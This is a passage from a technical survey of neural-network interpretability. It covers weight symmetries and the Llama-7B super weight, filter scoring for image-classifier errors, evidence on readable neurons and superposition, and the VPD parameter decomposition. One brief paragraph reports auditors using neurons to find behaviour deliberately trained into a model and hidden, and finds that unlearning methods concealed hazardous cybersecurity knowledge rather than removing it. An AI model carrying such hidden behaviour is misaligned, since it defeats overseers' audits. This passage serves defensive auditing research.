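A **rescaling symmetry** relates the two small networks. For any positive c, max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z), so multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes no prediction. Similarly, multiplying the weights vₖ of neuron 7003 in Llama-7B by 100 and dividing column 7003 of the down-projection by 100 leaves the model's output the same. The super weight would then be 100 times smaller, and its gradient 100 times larger.

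Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged, and the scores move with the neurons. A layer with k hidden neurons has k! such orderings. The number 7003 therefore has no meaning outside Llama-7B and models derived from it. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates before and after instruction tuning, which starts from the existing weights, but there is no reason to expect a new training run to produce one in the same column.

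Language models like Llama have a further symmetry, which affects the super weight more seriously. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation for a block F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is any nonlinear operation. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Replace x with Qx, W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. The block now computes

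QW_out σ(W_inQᵀQx) = QW_out σ(W_in x) = QF(x),

which is the old output in rotated coordinates. If every layer uses the same rotation, the model's final predictions stay the same. *QuaRot* (2024) explains why the normalization between blocks doesn't interfere: it divides the channels by their overall length, which a rotation leaves unchanged. (One first has to merge the normalization's own scale factors into the neighboring weights.)

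Suppose we apply this to Llama-7B with a rotation matrix whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64, which is possible for 4,096 channels. The super weight, w, then contributes w/64 or −w/64 to each of the 4,096 entries in its column. Setting one of these contributions to zero would reduce the original effect on channel 3968 by only 1/4,096. The rotated model would give the same answers as Llama-7B, but it would probably have no single weight that it can't do without.

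Engineers already use such rotations. *PrefixQuant* (2024) describes how rotations spread unusually large channels evenly across all channels, which makes a model easier to compress. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists reordering and rotation among the changes someone could make to disguise a copied model without affecting its outputs.

The outgoing weights of neuron 7003 make up column 7003 of the down-projection, and setting them all to zero has the same effect on the predictions before and after the rotation. The rotation mixes the rows of the down-projection, but it can't mix hidden neurons, because there is a nonlinear operation between their incoming and outgoing weights. A neuron's score is therefore more stable than the score of one of its weights.

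A score that changes under these symmetries describes a particular set of weights rather than the function they compute, since another model with identical behavior would have a different score. The weights in the three-sample regression had the same weakness, because they changed when someone recorded the features differently.

### When the encoding matters

This objection is weaker than it may seem, because a computer has to run the model in some particular encoding. Anyone who edits Llama-7B's weight file needs to know that the entry at row 3968, column 7003 is critical, even if a rotated copy of the model would have no such entry.

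The super weight matters in compression, where engineers save memory by rounding weights to a small number of levels, such as 16. A few very large weights force the levels far apart, which makes all the other weights less precise. Capping the large weights would reduce this problem but damage the super weight. Yu and colleagues therefore cap all the large weights, round everything, and then restore the super weight to its original precision. This preserves quality better than plain rounding, especially when many weights share the same levels. AWQ, an earlier compression method that searches for channels to protect, turned out to multiply the super weight of Llama-7B by 12.

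Further training also depends on the encoding. If both weights in each small network move against the slope of the output at x = 1, with a small step size η, the output falls by about η times the sum of the squared gradients. This sum is 9 + 4 = 13 for a = 2 and b = 3, and 1 + 36 = 37 for a = 6 and b = 1. The same training step therefore lowers the second network's output almost three times as much, even though the two networks made identical predictions before it. Scores for training samples that use products of gradients depend on the encoding for the same reason, which is appropriate because the effect of training depends on it too.

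The choice of score should therefore depend on the question. Scores for individual weights are useful for compressing, editing or repairing a particular set of weights, or for tracing a signal through it. But a claim about what the model has learned about horses or winter should also hold for a rotated copy of the model.

### Scoring the filters behind an image classifier's mistakes

*Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) used gradients to find the parameters responsible for an image classifier's mistakes. It scored filters instead of single weights. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, and many filters each respond to a particular edge, texture or shape.

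For an image with a known correct label, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss along every weight, and drop the signs.
2. Average the results over the weights of each filter, which gives one number s per filter.
3. Calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of s for that filter over a large set of images that the network did not train on.
4. Score the filter as (s − μ)/σ.

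Without the last two steps, filters in the early layers get high scores for almost every image. Standardizing the scores picks out the filters that are unusually sensitive for one image. A component like the super weight, which matters everywhere, would not stand out unless it mattered even more than usual. Standardizing also removes the effect of rescaling. Multiplying a filter's weights by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c divides s, μ and σ by c, so the score stays the same.

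Levin and colleagues tested the scores on ResNet-50, using the ImageNet photographs it had misclassified. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters for an image lowered the network's confidence in the wrong label by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most mistakes, 12% of them. Switching off more removed filters the network needed to recognize the right answer.

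In the repair experiment, they adjusted the filters instead of switching them off. For each misclassified image, they took one training step on that image alone, changing only the highest-scoring filters. Changing about 150 filters, or 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as changing the entire network. They then checked whether the step also corrected the ten misclassified images from a separate collection with the most similar filter scores. It corrected more of them when it changed the highest-scoring filters than when it changed random or low-scoring ones.

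The result follows partly from the method. The scores come from the gradient of the loss, and a training step uses the same gradient, so a step on high-scoring filters tends to lower the loss most. Two images with similar scores are also likely to respond to similar steps. The experiment shows that changing a small set of filters is enough to repair a mistake, but not that those filters had learned something wrong.

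It is hard for a person to see what went wrong from a list of 150 filters, so Levin and colleagues translated the scores back into pixels. They multiplied the scores of the chosen filters by 100 to get a target, then calculated which pixels to change to move the image's actual scores toward that target most quickly. The resulting heat map shows the parts of the picture that make those filters so sensitive.

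ResNet-50 labeled one photograph of a great white shark a killer whale. The heat map for the ten highest-scoring filters highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering the seal did not correct the label, which suggests that the network had not simply mistaken the seal for a killer whale. Covering all of the most strongly highlighted areas did correct it. The researchers also pasted the highlighted region onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks, and the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average.

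To check that this was not a lucky example, they trained another network on half of ImageNet and examined its mistakes on the other half. On average, covering the highlighted areas outside the main object made the right label more likely, while covering the same number of random pixels had no significant effect.

As with the horse classifier, the training photographs probably explain the shark result. Levin and colleagues point out that ImageNet pictures of killer whales often contain man-made structures that look like the boat.

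## Neurons as units people can read: the evidence up to November 2026

Levin and colleagues grouped an image classifier's weights into filters. In a language model, the usual group is the neuron. Neuron 7003 in Llama-7B, whose down-projection column contains the super weight, has 12,288 weights, with 4,096 in each of its two incoming lists and 4,096 in that column. The incoming weights affect the prediction only through a single number, the neuron's activation u. The neuron's entire effect on later layers is u times the fixed column.

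A person can therefore study a neuron by finding the inputs that make u large or by finding how the column changes the prediction. For years most researchers started from the inputs, and the results were discouraging. Several studies from 2026 also examined the effect on the prediction, and their conclusions were much more favorable.

### Searching for the input a neuron responds to most

The classic way to read a neuron is activation maximization, which searches for the input with the highest activation. The parameters stay fixed and the input varies:

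x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)].

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty for inputs that look unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The search usually starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly along the gradient of the expression in brackets to increase its value.

For a neuron in the first layer of an image classifier, with a(x) = max(0, w · x), the input that activates it most can be found without a search. Among all images with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one proportional to w gives the highest activation, so the best input is a picture of the neuron's incoming weights. People can read single weights in this layer because each one belongs to a pixel. In deeper layers, the weights multiply signals that have no predefined meaning, and finding the best input requires a search back through all the earlier layers.

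*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, shows that a search without a penalty can produce an image that looks like noise to a person. In its example, the search started from a random image and maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, which classified the result as a bell pepper. If a search starts from a photograph of a school bus instead, the final image may still look like a school bus while the network labels it "ostrich". Getting a recognizable picture depends on the penalty, which the researcher chooses.

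The starting image also matters when a neuron responds to two things. Suppose a neuron's activation is the larger of c, which measures how cat-like the image is, and k, which measures how car-like it is. If the search starts at c = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the slope is 1 for c and 0 for k, so the search only makes the image more cat-like. If it starts at c = 0.1 and k = 0.2, it only makes the image more car-like, so a single run shows just one of the two things the neuron responds to.

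A network has thousands of neurons, so researchers can easily publish only the few pictures that look like something recognizable. Mucsányi and colleagues object in their textbook that many of the pictures are not interpretable, and that they are no better than looking at data samples. Many researchers instead show real images or passages of text, choosing the ones from a large collection that activate a neuron most.

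Real images can also mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes how to build a network in which the images that most excite a unit differ from what the unit usually responds to. The paper's impossibility results also cover the use of top-ranked images as explanations. There is no reason to expect a mismatch this severe in an ordinary network, but a milder version of the problem is common because the top ten images show only a neuron's strongest responses.

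### The cat-and-car neuron and superposition

The inputs that weakly activated a neuron often seemed unrelated, and sometimes the inputs that strongly activated it did too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model trained for the paper, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

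The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea by fitting five concepts into two neurons. In an evenly spaced version, where activations can be negative, each concept has its own pair of values:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
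|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Eye | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Boat | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer can check for a concept by taking the dot product of the two activations with that concept's pair. If only "dog" is present, the result is 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and boat, and −0.81 for heart and eye. With a cutoff of 0.5, the layer detects only "dog".

The code fails if "dog" and "heart" are present together. The activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, and the dot products are 0.19 for dog, 0.19 for heart and 0.62 for apple, so the layer wrongly detects an apple. Five of the ten pairs clash in this way. But if each concept appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, a clash happens in only about one text in 2,000. The benefit of representing three extra concepts might well outweigh these errors. Bricken and colleagues report that their earlier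 experiments with toy models showed that training can produce superposition when the useful concepts are rare in the data.

In this example, neuron A is positive for dogs, apples and boats, so nobody could make sense of it alone. The readable units are the five directions. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the list x of neuron activations as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

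Each dᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ(x) is its strength for the current text, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total strength, so only a few directions are active at once. The team applied this method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons and studied one set of 4,096 directions in detail. Many of these directions were far easier to interpret than the neurons.

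Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the median neuron in that one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Another 2023 project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

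Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues showed with a model that has a single on-or-off neuron. The model sees four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens for the rest, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favor the mixed neuron, even though a single on-or-off neuron leaves no room for overlapping directions. The team had also tried to train models without superposition, and the neurons remained hard to interpret.

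### About 200 neurons for a choice between "is" and "are"

After 2023, much of the field worked with learned directions instead of neurons. Finding these directions requires training an autoencoder, whose reconstruction leaves an error that nobody can interpret, and the directions can themselves mix several concepts. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* whether the benefits of learned directions justified these drawbacks.

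They compared circuits, which are small sets of components that together account for a behavior. The behavior was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". The score m is the model's raw output for the right verb form minus its raw output for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they kept its components as they were and set all others to their average values over a dataset. The circuit's faithfulness is

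[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The team also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit to its average values. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference for the right verb should disappear.

The unit in this study is one neuron's activation at one token position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts twice. Earlier comparisons had often used the outputs of the feed-forward block, after the down-projection has mixed all the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching from these outputs to the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is probably because a rotation can mix a block's outputs but not its neurons, so a single output may not have a meaning of its own.

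Arora and colleagues had used integrated gradients to choose the components, and they also tried replacing it with RelP. RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values, so that each becomes a plain multiplication, and then computes gradient times value. It is closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heat maps. The model has 458,752 neurons at every token position. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results in both tests, roughly the same as the number of directions needed from sparse autoencoders.

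A small circuit can still be hard to read. When the team also selected the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Their second case was the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the model's combined raw output for its five most likely tokens, which left 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these that had especially meaningful descriptions, written by an automated system in an earlier project, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's label for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas"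 group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

The team chose the 23 neurons from the circuit because they were readable, so we can infer little from them about the other 234. Some of the labels are also approximate. For example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. A stronger result comes from a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23, which the team tested on all 50 questions in their dataset. They could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them by changing only this neuron's activation.

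### What counts as one job

Cammarata makes a much broader claim, that networks were never tangled in the way the superposition hypothesis suggests. The essay's unit is a neuron's pole, meaning either its positive or its negative activations. In Llama and similar models, a neuron's activation u is the product of two signals and can have either sign, so the neuron can add its column to the model's running signals or subtract it. Adding and subtracting can serve different functions.

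Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

These figures depend on the activation threshold. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for the Titanic, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. Counting only activations above half the maximum gives one job, while counting everything above a twentieth gives three related ones, which may or may not be considered a single theme. Cammarata acknowledges this, giving the example of a real Titanic neuron whose weak activations include general stories of voyages and technologies of the period. The essay adds that the tool used for the audits sometimes wrongly reported jobs as unrelated. Often the Titanic neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because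 it looked only at the preceding text.

The estimate also depends on what counts as related. Cammarata followed neurons through training and found that they begin to detect new patterns that develop from earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who sees only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, while Cammarata counts this development as ordinary generalization. The change from a median score of 0 to an estimate of 90% therefore comes partly from a more generous definition, and partly from different models and better tools.

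Cammarata's evidence on image models depends less on definitions. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car signal seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now writes that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so the car signal was not stored there for later use. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This suggests that flaws in the old design caused much of the difficulty of interpreting that layer. It doesn't rule out superposition in language models, which handle a far larger range of concepts.

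### Keeping the strongest activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplies measurements for the argument made by Cammarata, who is one of its authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its unit is one neuron's activation on one token.

In each layer, the router sends a token to experts with 4,096 neurons in total. The team kept the 320 strongest activations, or 7.8%, and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That isn't negligible, because if the loss is 2 per token, perplexity increases by about 6%. But it is a small increase for removing more than nine tenths of the expert neurons' activations, and it gives some justification for ignoring weak activations when describing what a neuron does.

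The rescaling symmetry can move a neuron up a ranking by activation strength without changing any prediction. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's column of output weights would prevent this. Training may keep the neurons' scales similar enough that the problem doesn't matter much.

The team then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Tigges and colleagues also found genuinely polysemantic neurons.

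For the third part of the study, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. When the team switched the neuron off and put in these predictions instead, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This figure applies to strong activations.
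- **Synthesis.** The model wrote new text to excite the neuron. Its texts produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is easy to pass because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. A vague description such as "American places" would probably separate texts that activate a Colorado neuron from random texts, but not from texts about Utah. The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description because the predictions have to replace the neuron's activations while the model runs. The synthesis test is a version of activation maximization in which a language model writes ordinary text, which avoids the noisy images without anyone having to define a penalty.

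### What a neuron adds to the prediction

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from a neuron's effect on the model's output rather than from the inputs that activate it. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron, and the automated description of those inputs does not mention the name.

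Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's column with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how small changes in a layer's signals affect the output, and averages the results over many texts. Applied to a neuron's column, it gives a list of words that the neuron makes more or less likely. But some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*. The lens could also miss an effect that is hard to express in single words.

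Shone and Dunlap checked whether a neuron's contribution in each case combined two unrelated concepts, and found that it did in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure isn't comparable to Cammarata's 90%, because it counts uses of neurons and Cammarata counts poles. A neuron that adds "John" to texts about software and to texts about the Bible clearly doesn't combine unrelated concepts by this test, but a rater who sees only its inputs might conclude that it has two separate functions.

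They also tested whether a column means the same thing in every layer by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. For attribution, adding up the contributions of neurons from different layers makes sense only if the layers use a common code.

Their third finding was that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow what was happening. But no single neuron stored the fact, so switching neurons off one at a time could miss all the neurons involved.

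In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained tools for detecting harmful text and steering a model's behavior. They chose neurons by the passages that activate them, their descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's column to the model's signals steered its behavior about as well as trained methods did.

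They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find behavior that someone had deliberately trained into the model and hidden. When they examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Practical tests like these usefully complement descriptions of neurons, because a misread neuron will make a poor detector.

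An experiment with learned vectors gives some reason for caution about reading a neuron's column as a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector to steer a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Two other vectors each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated one. A neuron's column is also a vector that the model adds at varying strengths, and always along with many others. Hewitt had to train the vectors to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such behavior is possible but not that ordinary neurons exhibit it.

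### More neurons per token in larger models

The figure of 320 neurons per layer comes from a single model. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 28, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

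In all four families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
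| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For a person trying to understand a prediction, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total. Describing each of the 286,000 neurons in ten words would take nearly three million words for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model.

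This is consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Those circuits had to preserve only the model's preference for one verb form over another, and they set the remaining neurons to average values, which disturbs a model less than setting them to zero. Preserving nearly everything about a model's predictions requires the larger numbers of neurons. A narrow question, such as why a model prefers "are" to "is", can have a short answer even when a full account of the same token would be impractically long.

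The post also questions the 7.8% figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Their test left untouched the model's shared expert, which processes every token. When the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the same rise in loss. The model is still sparse, but less strikingly so than the original figure suggested.

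The neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. A neuron is selective if few distinct tokens produce its strongest activations. In two other mixtures of experts, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method grouped the same tokens, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It is unknown whether this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

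None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, because a neuron could have a clear job even if the model needs 286,000 neurons at once. The post announces a separate labeling study to check the 90% estimate.

The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters, another pseudonymous critic, points out that people want to understand models mainly to know what they might do in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, on system prompts, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and proposes a sensible minimum standard: an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. A description of a Colorado neuron fails this standard if it only reveals that the text is about Colorado.

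### The weights inside a readable neuron

These results are all about neurons and do not make single weights readable. "Makes 'John' more likely" describes the combined effect of the 4,096 weights in the neuron's column and doesn't divide into a separate description for each weight.

In a rotated copy of the model, nearly all of the neuron's 12,288 weights have different values, but the neuron still makes "John" more likely in the same texts. A description of any one of the changed weights would no longer be correct.

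A readable neuron doesn't make the score of a single weight easier to interpret. People have to group parameters to get something they can name. A neuron is one such group, set by the network's design. VPD, a method for dividing a model's weight matrices into components, instead learns the groups from what the model does.

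## A small language model divided into parameter components

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The method splits each weight matrix of a language model into simple pieces and learns which pieces the model needs for each token. They found that a model with 67 million parameters used about 10,000 pieces in total and needed about 205 of them for an average token.

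### A mechanism spread over many weights

Bushnaq and colleagues don't use single weights as units because a mechanism can involve many weights, each of which can also take part in many other mechanisms. An attention layer lets each token draw on earlier tokens through several heads that work in parallel. In one layer of this model, for example, one of the six heads attends mostly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the "previous token head". But other heads in the layer also give the previous token a lot of attention.

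Using VPD, the team found one piece of the layer's query matrix and one piece of its key matrix that together produce this behavior. These two matrices determine how much a token attends to each earlier one. Both pieces have sizable entries in several heads. When the team subtracted the pair's contribution, the attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had a fair amount of it. The query matrix alone has 589,824 weights, and a list of the highest-scoring ones would probably not have revealed what they do together.

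The approach began with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all the model's parameters as one long vector and writes it as a sum:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C.

Each parameter component θ_c has as many entries as the model has parameters, so it can span several layers and share a weight with other components. The model should need as few components as possible for any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. Any set that includes the needed components should give the same output as the full model.

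A thousand full-size components for the 67-million-parameter model would mean storing 67 billion numbers. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call APD impractical because it requires too much computation and is too sensitive to training settings. Their replacement, SPD, works with small pieces of single matrices and tests them with random removals. The team used both methods mainly on toy models. VPD builds on SPD by adding removals chosen to do as much damage as possible.

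### Splitting a matrix into two pieces

A rank-one piece is a matrix of the form uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. Given the signals h, it computes the dot product v · h and outputs u multiplied by that number. The piece therefore responds only to the part of h that lies along v, and its output is always a multiple of u.

Take the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

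- A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)
- B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |

If the model only receives inputs like the first two, only one piece is needed for each input. But all four weights contain a part of each piece. The 3 in the top left corner, for instance, is 2 from A plus 1 from B, so setting it to zero would change the output for both inputs.

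We could also split W by rows, into a piece with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (1, 3). These pieces are also rank-one and add up to W, but the model would need both for every input in the table. Both splits are algebraically valid, so VPD chooses between them based on which pieces the model can do without on real text.

VPD can use more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent overlapping concepts, as the superposition hypothesis requires. The pieces also remain valid under the rotations that made single weights hard to interpret. Rotating the channels changes the entries of v but rotates h in the same way, so v · h stays the same.

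### Removing pieces in every combination

Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to find out which pieces matter on a given token. It takes the language model's internal signals and returns an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece at each token. A piece with importance 1 must stay, while removing a piece with importance 0, fully or partly, should not change the model's output.

The method tests these values by multiplying each piece by a factor

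m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is any number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, then m is always 1. If g = 0, then m can be anything from 0 (the piece is gone) to 1 (the piece is intact). The model then runs with the altered matrices, and training penalizes any difference between its output probabilities and the original ones.

Removing all the unneeded pieces at once is not enough, because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose the split of W also included a piece P with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0), along with its opposite, −P. For the input (1, 1), removing both has no effect, but removing only −P changes the output from (4, 4) to (9, 4). A test that always removed them together would wrongly treat both as unneeded.

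The paper gives a more extreme example, a decomposition that works like a lookup table. It has one made-up component for each training text. On any given text, that text's component reproduces the model's output, and all the others are marked as unneeded. This decomposition would pass the simple test perfectly without containing any information about how the model works. It fails when the other texts' components can be switched on, because they interfere.

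There are too many combinations to try them all, so VPD uses two kinds of sample. In the first, each piece gets a random value of r. In the second, an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the values of r and make the output as wrong as possible. The team found that if training left out the second kind, this search could produce outputs worse than random guessing. The problem was not visible in results averaged over random removals.

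### Keeping the pieces few and simple

A decomposition could pass all these tests by marking every piece as important. VPD therefore adds a penalty of gᵖ for each piece at each token, where g is the piece's importance. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty for an importance of 0.1 rises from 0.01 to about 0.4. This pushes small values to zero.

This penalty doesn't prevent one piece from doing two unrelated jobs. In some decompositions, the researchers saw pieces whose job depended on whether v · h was strongly positive or strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron in Cammarata's essay. They added a second penalty,

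gᵖ · log₂(1 + n),

where n is the sum of the piece's gᵖ over the whole batch of text. If one piece has an importance of 1 on 1,000 tokens, the penalties add up to 1,000 · log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. If two pieces split those tokens evenly, the total is about 8,970. Splitting is therefore about 10% cheaper if each token needs only one of the two.

A final penalty keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights. Any part of a matrix that the pieces leave out goes into a remainder, so the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the matrix. The method always gives this remainder an importance of zero, so the model should work without it.

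### How much of the model the pieces capture

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split all 24 matrices in its attention and feed-forward blocks, but not the matrices that translate tokens into signals and back, which contain more than half of the parameters. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. An average token required 205 of these, or 2.1%.

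The original model's loss on new text is 2.71. The table shows how well the model predicts when the pieces, without the remainder, replace its matrices.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones in full, others reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
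| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far into its training the original model had the same loss as the reduced model. A value of 8% means that the reduced model predicts only as well as the original did after 8% of its training. Bushnaq (2024) argued for this kind of measure in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, though both look the same on a linear scale.

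By this measure, keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero sets the model back to about an eighth of the way through training. The pieces marked as unneeded must therefore contribute something together, even if each one adds little. The result still compares well with earlier work. The paper cites a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions that recovered 10% by the same measure when it replaced the signals at just one layer of GPT-4. The two models may have been trained with different efficiency, though, which affects the percentages.

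Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward block with a wider network that has few active units at a time. VPD reached a lower loss for a given number of active units. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods toward the same goals, but the choice of goal affected VPD less than it affected transcoders.

### The collapse under a longer search

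The results are much less favorable under the adversarial search. The team used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure the difference between the original output probabilities and those after the worst removals the search could find.

| Steps of adversarial search | Difference from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
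| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would score at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the altered model does far worse than uniform guessing. These removals affect only pieces that VPD had marked as at least partly unneeded.

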